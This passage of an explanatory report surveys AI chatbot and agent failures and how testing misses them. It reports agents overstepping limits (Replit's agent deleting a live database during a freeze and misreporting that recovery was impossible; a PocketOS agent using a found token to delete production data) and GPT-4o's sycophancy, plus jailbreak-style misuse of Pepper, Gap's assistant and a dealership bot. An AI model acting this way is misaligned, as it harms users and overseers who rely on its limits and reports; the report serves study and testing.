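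Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how the developer Maksim Soltan found a way to use Pepper, Chipotle's support chatbot, as a free language model. Rob Dezendorf then connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max, which let programmers use the chatbot for coding work. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project "started as a joke" but that many programmers can't afford the AI tools they want. Chipotle soon changed Pepper so that the connection stopped working, and it had not sued when Gizmodo's article appeared.

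It is unclear which model wrote the code. The project's page, quoted in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026), described Pepper as running on "IPsoft Amelia (not Claude, not GPT)". Gizmodo also names Amelia and contrasts it with newer chatbots that run on ChatGPT. But Amelia is the software that manages the conversation. A chatbot that took burrito orders in 2020 probably could not write Python on request, so somebody probably added a general-purpose language model later. Neither account identifies that model, and the project's developers may have seen only the name of the software in front of it, so the claim that it was "not Claude, not GPT" is unconfirmed.

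It is also unclear whether the early screenshots were real. V8 Global's *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake*, a post on a business network's blog, says the Chipotle example was "confirmed Photoshopped" but doesn't say who confirmed it. Wolfe's *This AI Coding Tool Runs on Burritos* says Chipotle first dismissed the reports as "misinformation" and later patched the chatbot, but the post is promotional and gives no source for the dismissal.

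Chipotle had reason to be suspicious, since a popular account on X had posted a false story on February 7 that the company's chief executive planned to raise prices because many customers were well off. Other users reshared it 12,000 times, according to Restaurant Business' *For restaurants, 'fake news' is becoming a real problem*, and national news outlets picked it up.

Even so, the evidence that Pepper wrote code is fairly good. Gizmodo reports it as fact and interviewed a developer who had published a tool that relied on Pepper's ability to code. Chipotle then changed its product to stop the tool, which it wouldn't have needed to do if Pepper could only take orders. This doesn't prove that any particular screenshot from March is authentic, because someone could have faked an image of something Pepper really did.

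The first fix may also have been incomplete or temporary. CX Foundation reported in March that the problem was over, but the ChipotlAI Max page, which Downes linked to on June 5, still described Pepper as live. Perhaps the March change blocked only some wordings, or covered only one of the ways customers could reach Pepper, or Chipotle undid it by accident. Public accounts don't explain the discrepancy. In any of these cases, a company would need to rerun its out-of-scope tests after a fix, through every channel the assistant serves.

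A functional test based on Pepper's launch description would not have caught the problem. It would have checked that Pepper finds the right restaurant, adds the extra guacamole and takes the payment. Pepper could pass all of these checks and still write Python. A single request for a short program would probably have exposed the problem, if the tester had thought to send one.

CX Foundation calls the Chipotle case a simple, benevolent example of jailbreaking, but also says the chatbot, Pepper, was "nudged off task". The second description fits better, because a jailbreak gets around a rule and there is no public evidence that Pepper had a rule against writing code when users first asked it to.

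According to the project page, Pepper could solve programming exercises from the website LeetCode and reverse a linked list, a standard exercise for beginners. Many models can do both, so these examples set only a lower bound on Pepper's capability level.

Chipotle's terms of use forbid users to alter its services except as reasonably necessary for their "intended purpose". A law professor told Gizmodo that connecting Pepper to a coding tool falls outside that purpose, but that damages would be hard to quantify because Chipotle's costs were not meaningfully affected. CX Foundation thought the company had risked spending a lot on the model. Neither gave a figure for the cost to Chipotle. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, compared the developers' use of Pepper to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco and thought a criminal case unlikely.

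### Amazon's Rufus

Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus launched in February 2024. According to Fortune (2025), it can browse Amazon's site, recommend products and put them in a shopper's cart. On March 6, 2026, a user on X posted an example under the heading "Use Claude for free through Amazon customer support!" CX Foundation identifies the assistant as Rufus and calls the example very similar to Chipotle's.

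The post is weak evidence of which company's model wrote the answer, because a user can't reliably tell that from a chat window. The evidence that Rufus acted outside its purpose is stronger, because Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, later gave CX Foundation another example. By March 24, Amazon had not tightened Rufus's limits.

Amazon may not have regarded this as a defect. It sells so many kinds of goods that its shopping assistant, Rufus, has good reason to discuss camping, chemistry sets or programming textbooks. A rule that Rufus must talk only about shopping would therefore exclude few topics. To test for surplus capability, Amazon would first have to decide where advice about a product ends and unrelated work begins. It might let Rufus compare two books on Python but not write a customer's program.

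Rufus could pass every test of its recommendations and cart whatever limit Amazon chose, or if Amazon never chose one.

### Gap's assistant and its supplier

The chatbot on the clothing company Gap's website runs on software from Sierra, a startup valued at $10 billion. The Information, a technology news site, reports that somebody persuaded the chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor".

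The Information describes these as topics that the chatbot "wasn't supposed to touch", so Sierra or Gap had apparently decided on a limit, which failed when a user pushed against it. Pepper, by contrast, may have had no limit at all. Having a limit also makes the problem harder to find before release, because the chatbot would have passed a test if it had declined a single question about Nazi Germany. To find the problem, the tester would have had to keep trying, as a hostile customer would.

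Two companies were also involved, and each could have assumed the other was doing this testing. Gap knows which subjects would embarrass a clothing shop, while Sierra knows how its software enforces limits and can see how people try to get around them on its other customers' sites. Gap would have learned nothing about how well Sierra's limits worked from a purchase test that covered only sizes, orders and returns.

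This is one of the better-documented cases because Sierra apologised, which it probably wouldn't have done if the conversation hadn't taken place. But the phrase "bad actor" comes from the supplier, which had an interest in making the failure look like an attack.

### A reporter's trials of Glean and AutoRabit

After the Gap incident, a reporter from The Information tried other companies' chatbots. One was on the website of Glean, which makes AI search software for businesses. When the reporter asked how much vodka to buy for a holiday party of about 20 people, the chatbot suggested two or three bottles. It also answered medical and legal questions about a guest getting hurt at the party.

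AutoRabit helps software developers manage their code. Its chatbot answered a question about psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, and advised first-time users to take a smaller dose.

These trials are better evidence than an anonymous screenshot because a named publication reported them, and the reporter chose the questions and saw the answers. The questions had nothing to do with either company's business, and the reporter describes no trick for getting an answer. They resemble the plain out-of-scope questions that Lei and colleagues put to their simulated assistants.

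These cases also show that a check like this takes little effort. A tester at Glean could have asked about vodka in less than a minute, but no requirement for a chatbot that explains business software would have prompted that question.

Drug advice may be worse for AutoRabit than free code was for Chipotle, because a reader could act on it and come to harm. Both assistants nevertheless failed in the same way, by answering from general knowledge that their operators did not need.

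### A recipe bot and a teddy bear

In an earlier case, from 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE offered an online tool called the Savey Meal-bot, which used a language model to suggest recipes for the leftovers customers typed in. The Guardian reported that August that people had soon entered household products instead, and that the bot had suggested a drink that would have given off toxic gas, describing it as refreshing. The company said that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately, and promised to keep improving its controls.

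The case is poor evidence of surplus capability, although it became famous as an AI chatbot out of control. The bot's job was to write recipes, and it did so with an input that wasn't food, much as a calendar might accept February 30. A tester using equivalence partitioning would try at least one inedible ingredient. The company could also have prevented the problem, whatever model it used, by having customers choose from a fixed list of foods.

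The teddy bear Kumma, made by FoloToy, is harder to classify. It held spoken conversations with children through OpenAI's GPT-4o. The American consumer group PIRG tested it for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, its annual report on toy safety. Kumma told the testers where to find dangerous household objects such as knives and matches, and it discussed sexual practices in detail. FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety review, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. The bear was back on sale before the end of November.

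A child can ask a toy about anything, so Kumma had no narrow task comparable to taking an order. The answers were unacceptable because of the listener's age. Still, no children's toy needs the model's knowledge of sexual practices, and testing whether the bear could tell a story or answer a question about dinosaurs would not have revealed that knowledge. PIRG also found that the safeguards weakened in longer conversations, so short test cases could have missed the problem even if some of them had asked about knives.

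PIRG's testers found the fault with a method that an acceptance tester could also have used. Without inside access, they held long conversations with the toy about a list of subjects unsuitable for children.

### Failures that functional tests can catch

Air Canada's chatbot often appears in the same lists, but its failure was giving a customer wrong information about the airline's own policy. The customer asked about bereavement fares, and the chatbot said he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket, although the policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected an argument that CX Foundation summarises as the chatbot being "responsible for its own actions".

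The customer used an airline's chatbot for its intended purpose, asking about the airline's own fares. A tester could have taken the question from the policy page and checked the chatbot's answer against it. The conversation also took place in November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The mistake did not require a general-purpose model, since an older chatbot with an outdated script could have made it too.

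Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, helps customers place orders and arrange deliveries. In February 2026, customers reported that it had started talking about its mother unprompted. According to CX Foundation, Woolworths removed that part of the script and thought the remarks probably came from its staff's effort to make Olive more personable. If so, somebody had written the remarks and could have read them before release. A functional test could also have caught them, but only if the tester read the whole reply. An automatic check that the delivery was booked for the right day would have missed them.

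Virgin Money had the opposite problem in 2025, when its chatbot treated the word "virgin" in a customer's message as offensive. The bank's name must be one of the most common things its customers type, so even a small set of realistic test messages should have included it.

In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a former employee of X, got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a car for $1. The dealership did not honour the agreement. TechTarget published the view of a penetration tester, someone companies hire to attack their systems, who at first saw no significant business threat in the exchange because the dealership was never going to honour it.

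The subject was in scope because a dealership sells cars, but a customer's instructions led the chatbot to a bad answer. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, this was a capability downgrade. An ordinary question about the price of a car would not have revealed it, but a negative test that the chatbot never agrees to an unauthorised price could have caught it if the tester had also tried giving the chatbot instructions.

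Business Insider reported that another visitor had got the same chatbot to write Python code, which does involve surplus capability. That was more than two years before the posts about Pepper, but the $1 car became the more famous story.

For each assistant, the table lists a test that would probably have exposed the failure and shows whether a tester working from the requirements would have written it.

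| Assistant | Test that would probably have exposed the failure | Would the requirements lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chipotle's Pepper, Amazon's Rufus | Ask for a short computer program | No |
| Gap's assistant | Keep pressing it to discuss a forbidden subject | Only if they state the limit and call for hostile testing |
| Glean, AutoRabit | Ask about party supplies or drugs | No |
| PAK'nSAVE's recipe bot | Enter something inedible as an ingredient | Yes, as an invalid input |
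| FoloToy's Kumma | Hold a long conversation that turns to subjects unsuitable for children | Only if they define what is unsuitable |
| Chevrolet dealership, $1 car | Tell it to accept any offer, then make one | Only if they forbid unauthorised prices |
| Air Canada | Ask about bereavement fares and check the policy | Yes |
| Woolworths' Olive | Place an order and read the whole reply | Yes |
| Virgin Money | Use the bank's name in a message | Yes |

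Some companies' chatbots have failed in several ways in one conversation. In 2024, for instance, the parcel firm DPD's chatbot swore and wrote a poem criticising DPD at a customer's request.

### The McDonald's story

A month after the Chipotle posts, a similar story spread that McDonald's customer-service chatbot had written Python code and then asked whether the user wanted McNuggets. According to V8 Global, the magazine Fast Company looked into the story, and McDonald's investigated internally and found no evidence that it had happened. The screenshots and videos were probably fabricated.

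V8 Global isn't a strong source either. It dates the story to late 2024, but it also says the Chipotle case came a month earlier, which points to April 2026. Nobody has produced better evidence that the McDonald's incident was real, so it can't count as a case.

Pignati (2026), in *McDonald's Chatbot*, a post on the website of the security company NeuralTrust, still treats the story as fact and calls it "straightforward and repeatable". The page gives October 2026 as its latest update. Pignati explains why the incident happened, saying that the chatbot had "presumably" gone through legal review and standard quality checks, and recommends NeuralTrust's own product as a remedy.

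Pignati is right that a system prompt doesn't remove any of a model's abilities. This explains how such an incident could happen, but it isn't evidence that this one did.

V8 Global makes the reverse mistake by suggesting that readers should have doubted the story because McDonald's engineers were unlikely to have missed such an obvious weakness. Developers often miss it. About 43% of the published prompts that Zhang and colleagues analysed contained no limits. The story was plausible, but readers could verify it only by checking with McDonald's or trying the chatbot themselves.

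### What case reports can and cannot establish

A single authentic case proves that a finished product can give the public capabilities beyond those it needs. Pepper, which Chipotle built for food orders, also did other work, and Glean's chatbot did work outside business software. These cases are evidence against a manager's belief that a product's purpose limits what its model will do.

Case reports can't show how common the problem is. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many assistants people tried and how many declined, and hardly anyone posts a screenshot of a chatbot refusing to write code. A screenshot also doesn't show how many attempts the user needed. The application-store study, despite its limits, could report 144 out of 199 because the researchers recorded failures as well as successes.

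The cases that become known are also unrepresentative. People share a burrito chatbot that writes Python because it is funny. If the parcel company's assistant translated a tenancy agreement, the customer would have no reason to complain and nobody else would find it interesting. The company might notice only if it read its chat logs or saw an unexplained rise in its bill. Public reports therefore probably overrepresent famous brands and amusing contrasts relative to useful but unremarkable work outside the assistant's purpose.

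Some people who report these failures have something to sell. Hooda's company tests AI agents, and CX Foundation's article names it among the products readers could buy. This is a reason to look for confirmation of the Chipotle report from someone else, which Gizmodo's interviews and Chipotle's later fix provide. It doesn't make the report false, and a testing specialist is likely to notice such a fault. Companies, however, have an incentive to call a report false or its author a bad actor. Once a company changes its chatbot, outsiders can no longer repeat the original test.

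None of the accounts of Pepper, Rufus or the Gap assistant describes the tests that the company ran before release. In 2022, when Chipotle was testing a kitchen robot called Chippy, it said it would gather feedback from staff and customers before deciding on a national launch. Chipotle may have tested Pepper quite differently.

An outsider therefore can't tell whether Chipotle never tested an off-topic request, tested one and saw Pepper decline it, or knew about the behaviour and accepted it. The first explanation fits what researchers have found about ordinary practice and may well be correct. The second is also possible, because a company could have tested Pepper before somebody changed the model behind it. To choose between them, an investigator would need the test cases, their dates, and a record of which model was running on each date.

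## Case reports of excess access and of changes after approval

Pepper and Glean's chatbot both went beyond their purpose by writing text. A feature that can also change records, send links or delete files can do more harm, even if its model only does the kind of work the company bought it for. A feature that stayed within its approval at release can also exceed it later, after somebody changes the model or another part.

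### Skill multiplied by access

What a feature can do depends on both its model's skill and its permissions, and each amplifies the effect of the other. Suppose the parcel company uses the same model in two features, one that can only read the depot's schedule and one that can also change it. If the model misunderstands a message in the first feature, a customer gets a wrong delivery date. The same misunderstanding in the second could cancel a whole day's round. A benchmark of the model would give both features the same score.

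The multiplication is a simplification. A weak model with write access can still do damage by making mistakes, so a company can't make a feature safe just by choosing a less capable model. Read access isn't harmless either if it includes strangers' addresses.

Functional tests miss excess access much as they miss excess capability. If the assistant lacks a permission it needs, a test case fails and somebody grants the permission. If it has permissions it doesn't need, like the divorce counsellor with a maps plug-in, every case still passes. A developer under time pressure therefore has a reason to grant broad access, and no failing test will prompt anyone to narrow it.

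Some teams limit access anyway. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that investigates faults in live systems through a layer of software that hides the systems' details. The agent can only write bug reports for engineers to review. Other teams let an agent make changes in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, then apply fixed checks before any change reaches the live system.

### Replit's coding agent

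Replit is a platform where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

It did so during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to the live system. The freeze seems to have been instructions to the agent rather than a lock on the database. SaaStr says the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

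Lemkin then asked about recovery, and the agent replied that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Lemkin got the data back. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. Many news reports repeated this explanation, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates accounts of its own behaviour in the same way as any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about a simple matter of fact.

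The cause of the agent's access is clearer. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports that Replit used the same database for preview, testing and the live service. SaaStr calls this the biggest issue and admits that its team had never considered the possibility.

The agent deleted the data using only an ability it needed for its job. Developers constantly create test records and clear them out, so an agent that builds applications with databases has to be able to delete data. If the same command had run in a separate test database, Lemkin might have lost a few minutes. An acceptance test would have had the agent build an application, add a table and display a list, and the agent could have passed no matter which database its commands reached.

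Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". In the post, which NDTV quotes, Masad said Replit had started over the weekend to separate development databases from production ones automatically, "to prevent this categorically". The company also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing the code.

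"Categorically" is a fair word for this kind of fix because the fix doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because if it deletes a table from the development database, publishing the application can delete that table from the production database too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so protection in this case depends on the user reading the warning.

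The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. The records were real but belonged to a demonstration app, and heise online puts Lemkin's loss at around 100 hours of work.

### A key that opened too much

In April 2026, a coding agent caused a similar deletion using a permission that nobody had meant to give it. The agent was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS in its staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live service, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. According to the AI Incident Database, it searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. An access token lets any program that presents it act on an account. The volume held the production database, and the startup and its customers faced about 30 hours of disruption.

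PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The incident database entry attributes this to the lack of any way to restrict Railway tokens. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed but the sign-up process didn't make the choice obvious. The easiest route produced a token with "more access than the work required". Both accounts agree on the access that PocketOS's token gave.

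This case shows more clearly than Replit's how an agent's capability multiplies the effect of excess access. A fixed script for managing domains would have used the token only for domains, however much the token allowed. The excess began to matter once a program on the same machine could read files, recognise a key and write its own request to Railway. A list of the agent's official tools might not have included deleting volumes. To find out what such an agent can reach, a tester also has to check the credentials stored where it works.

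Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and added the same 48-hour delay to the interface. Tom's Hardware reports that it is also reassessing its token permissions. Like Replit, Railway responded by changing what an agent can do to live data.

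Railway's newer connection for AI tools limits agents to a predefined set of actions, but an agent can still choose the wrong one. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in saying that this limit means agents can't "go rogue" through the connection.

### Meta's account-recovery assistant

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media reports that the assistant could reset passwords and do other account maintenance. From April 17, attackers took over Instagram accounts by using the assistant to send password-reset links to email addresses that didn't belong to the owners.

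Meta discovered the problem on May 31, more than six weeks later. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that 20,225 people were affected. The true figure may be lower because, according to SecurityWeek, the legitimate owners may have accessed some of the accounts Meta counted. The attack appears to have worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

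In its notice to the attorney general, which Gizmodo quotes, Meta says "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta blames a bug in a separate piece of code, which failed to check that the address matched the account.

This may well be true in a narrow sense. A locked-out user who typed the right address would have received a link, and a functional test of that request would have passed. But customers use the whole system, which sent reset links to strangers. The task required permission to send a link only to the address on file, but the assistant could in effect send one to any address.

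The model's skill mattered much less here than in the PocketOS case, because an ordinary web form with the same bug could have let the same people in. The fault would therefore have been easy to test for. A tester could have entered somebody else's address, or replaced the model with a mock that requested a reset to the wrong address. Meta disabled the tool, reset passwords and began a full review of the recovery process, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026).

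### DPD's chatbot after an update

Excess access can exist from the first day. In other cases, a company approves one system and its customers later meet another.

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp tried to trace a missing parcel using the delivery firm DPD's chatbot. It couldn't help, so Beauchamp tried other requests. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that the chatbot swore, wrote a haiku criticising DPD, and called the company "the worst delivery firm in the world". One of Beauchamp's posts got 800,000 views in 24 hours.

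DPD confirmed that the chatbot was its own. The company said it had used AI in its chat "successfully for a number of years" and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. It switched off the AI part.

If DPD is right, no test from the chatbot's original launch could have shown what Beauchamp would find. But the company didn't say what it had updated. It might have installed a new model, rewritten the instructions or broken a filter. A chatbot that had run for years by January 2024 probably started on older technology that could not compose a haiku on request, so the update may have introduced a general-purpose model. Alternatively, the chatbot may have been able to write poems for months before anyone asked for one.

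The University of Sydney (2026) instead attributes the problem to DPD launching customer-facing AI without adequate oversight. Both explanations can be true, since releasing an update without testing for this sort of behaviour is itself a failure of oversight. DPD's explanation is more flattering to the company because it confines the problem to a single day. Outsiders would need a record of the chatbot's answers from before the update to check DPD's explanation.

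The case is an imperfect example of a feature that worked. Beauchamp called the chatbot "utterly useless at answering any queries", so it might also have failed a good set of tracking tests.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a much fuller account of an update that went wrong, including which checks the company made before release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

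| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether replies felt helpful and fitted OpenAI's principles | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
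| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | Not part of the launch process | None |

The last row is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Unlike the parcel company, which has no requirement about off-topic requests, OpenAI had a requirement but no launch test for it. A table linking every requirement to a test, which the testing syllabuses recommend, would have shown that the test was missing.

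The A/B test missed the sycophancy, which could even have improved the result because people often like agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes had each looked beneficial separately but together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It helped weaken the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also measured such ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please the people rating it.

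OpenAI then had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few experts. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

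The GPT-4o update is evidence about conduct: a model can become more willing to go along with its users while most of its developer's tests look good. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update gave the model new abilities, and ChatGPT has no narrow task to stray from. In the parcel company's assistant, such a model might be easier to talk into giving an undeserved refund or helping with French homework, but this is a guess, because OpenAI's account doesn't cover how the update behaved inside other companies' products.

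An integrator may not know that a model has changed. OpenAI didn't announce this update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. Companies that use a model through an API can often choose a fixed version, which protects them from some unexpected changes. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

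### What regression tests catch

After a change, careful teams run *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has broken. Suppose the parcel company's supplier replaces the model and the company reruns its 100 cases.

| Change in the new model | What the 100 cases would show |
|---|---|
| It misreads dates or words its tool requests differently | Failures |
| It declines honest refund claims | Failures |
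| It writes much better computer code | Nothing |
| It helps with homework that the old model declined | Nothing |
| It gives way more easily to a persistent customer | Failures only if a case includes such a customer |

Changes that produce no failures can be large. The probability that a customer gets working code is the probability that the assistant agrees to try, multiplied by the probability that it then succeeds. Suppose the old assistant, which uses the weaker model from the Rasch example, agrees to 10% of requests for difficult programs and completes about 12% of those it attempts. Then about 1.2% of requests produce working code. If the assistant still agrees to 10% of requests with the stronger model, which completes about 88% of attempts, the share rises to about 8.8%, roughly seven times as much.

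If the new model agrees to 30% of off-topic requests, the share becomes 26.4%, or 22 times the original figure. The average score on the 100 parcel cases has risen from 98 to almost 100, so the company would reasonably call the update an improvement. A test of how often the assistant declines off-topic requests would detect the rise in agreement from 10% to 30%, but not the rise in skill.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles one that Lei and colleagues measured in Qwen-3 8B. Switching on the model's reasoning mode made it answer both in-scope and out-of-scope questions more often.

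Regression tests are valuable for the opposite problem, in which a new model does the feature's job worse. Because of this problem, some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep an old model in service alongside newer ones. Engineers adjust the prompts, surrounding software and evaluations to one model's behavior, so a more capable model that behaves differently may do worse. Some teams also avoid training models further for their own purposes, partly because they would have to repeat that expensive work after each upgrade.

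A functional test catches this kind of failure well. If the new model puts a tracking number in the wrong field, a tracking test case fails, and the company can keep using the old model while engineers adapt the prompt.

The teams kept the old model for other reasons, but doing so also preserves its capability level and refusal behavior until the supplier withdraws it. If all of a team's workflows still work with the new model, no failed test gives the team a reason to delay the upgrade.

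## How to measure the capability of the model inside a feature

To find out how much more a new model can do, a company that upgrades the model in a feature needs a different kind of test from functional acceptance testing. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) distinguishes two approaches. *Task-oriented* evaluation scores a system on the tasks it was designed to solve, while *ability-oriented* evaluation describes the system by its cognitive abilities. Task-oriented evaluation suited most AI systems at the time because they had a single job, such as playing chess. The parcel company's model wasn't designed for a particular job, so a score on delivery questions covers only the job the company gave it.

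*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) explains the difference between a test score and an ability with an agent that solves mazes. The share of mazes it solves depends on which mazes the tester picked, and adding easy ones raises the share even though the agent is no better. A measure of maze-solving ability should stay the same when the mix changes, and the tester has to know how difficult each maze is to get such a measure.

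### Raising the difficulty until the model fails

Suppose the parcel company wants to know how well its model can program. It collects ten tasks at each of six levels of difficulty. The easiest ask for a script that adds up a column of figures, and the hardest involve faults in large programs that have defeated experienced engineers. For the two invented models from the Rasch example, the formula predicts these pass rates:

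| Difficulty of the tasks | Model with θ = 2 | Model with θ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 12% | 88% |
| 6 | 2% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 12% |

The figure to report is the difficulty at which the pass rate falls to half, which is 2 for one model and 6 for the other. With 60 tasks spread like this, the standard error of that figure is about 0.45 for either model. With the 100 parcel cases, the standard error for the stronger model would be about 5.5, far too large to distinguish it from the weaker one.

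If the model passes most of the hardest tasks, the test is still too easy to measure its full capability. This is hard to fix for the leading models, because few companies employ anyone who can write problems those models fail. A company can borrow hard tasks from public benchmarks, but the model may have seen the answers in training.

Results on one series of programming tasks are also weak evidence of ability in languages, law or computer security. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) addresses this by having a language model follow written rubrics to rate how much of each of several abilities a task demands. Evaluators then run the system on a large set of rated tasks, plot its success against the demand for each ability, and read off an ability profile. In the paper's example, a system with the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a new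 task that demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task needs level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2.

An integrator could use the same numbers to describe surplus capability. If the delivery job demands (1, 1, 2, 0), a model with the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) meets every demand with a surplus of (0, 1, 2, 2). The functional tests would cover the demands, but only the profile would reveal the surplus.

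### Why a low score may mean little effort

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The framework separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A model that refuses a programming task or misunderstands the answer format has failed to perform but may still be competent.

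Elicitation means removing such other explanations for a failure. Evaluators improve the prompt, give the model suitable tools, let it retry, and sometimes train it further. In 2024, METR, an American research organisation that tests AI agents, advised evaluators to read the failed attempts and separate real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals and broken tools, that modest further work could fix.

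The number of attempts alone can change the result. The weaker invented model passes a hard programming task about 12% of the time. Given ten independent attempts and a test that picks out any working program, it succeeds about 72% of the time. The same model could look poor or fairly good at programming, depending on how many attempts the evaluator paid for. Noam Brown of OpenAI has pointed out that benchmark performance increasingly scales with the computing power allowed, as thezvi reports in *AI #172*.

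*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different methods of prompting, steering and further training can expose different fractions of what a model can do. Nobody can try them all, so a measured level is a lower bound. A success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a model that fails may still be able to do the task with a method the evaluator didn't try.

Even well-resourced developers miss harmful capabilities before release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release. The document concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

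A low score is therefore hard to interpret without a record of the effort behind it. If the parcel company reports that "the model failed all ten of the hardest tasks", it should also report whether the model had one attempt or fifty, whether it could run its own code, and whether anybody tried to improve the prompt.

### Three routes for an integrator

An integrator can read the supplier's published evaluations, test the bare model itself, or test the finished feature.

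| Route | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's published evaluations | Results on hard or dangerous tasks that the integrator couldn't run | The integrator's own prompt, documents and tools, and any ability the supplier left out |
| Tests of the bare model | How far the model can go without the integrator's instructions and filters | Whether the feature's constraints hold |
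| Tests of the finished feature | What customers can get from it now | Abilities that the constraints currently hide |

Published evaluations are the cheapest source of capability measurements, and for subjects such as biological weapons they are the only sensible one for a parcel company. But *FUSE* (2026) finds that existing measurements of dangerous capabilities, including those in suppliers' reports, are specific to one vendor, cover a single capability, or cannot be combined with others into one profile. A company comparing two suppliers may find that each tested something different.

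The reports also vary in how well they justify their elicitation effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies. In one policy, the developer promises to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools in elicitation to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The review gave the policy 50% on this criterion because it didn't show that the effort would match a determined attacker's.

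Model announcements provide another kind of lower bound on capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing the models designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A parcel company can infer that such a model far exceeds the needs of a delivery chat, but not where the model would fail, because announcements present selected successes.

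Testing the bare model lets the integrator choose the tasks. The integrator should remove its own system prompt and filters but keep suitable tools, since a model that cannot run code will appear less capable at programming than it is. Testing five subjects with 60 tasks each and five attempts per task takes 1,500 runs. If each run uses 10,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output (a token is a word or part of one), the test costs about $420 at Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Long programming tasks could easily cost ten times as much.

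Even the "bare" model may include the supplier's own safeguards. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations get Mythos. Safeguards complicated outside testing of an earlier version, Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a safeguard flagged a prompt sent through the programming interface, the tester got a refusal and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, recorded the fallback to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in its index.

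Counting refusals and excluding them are both legitimate, but they measure different things. An integrator should therefore report results both ways and treat the supplier's safeguards as one more constraint that could change.

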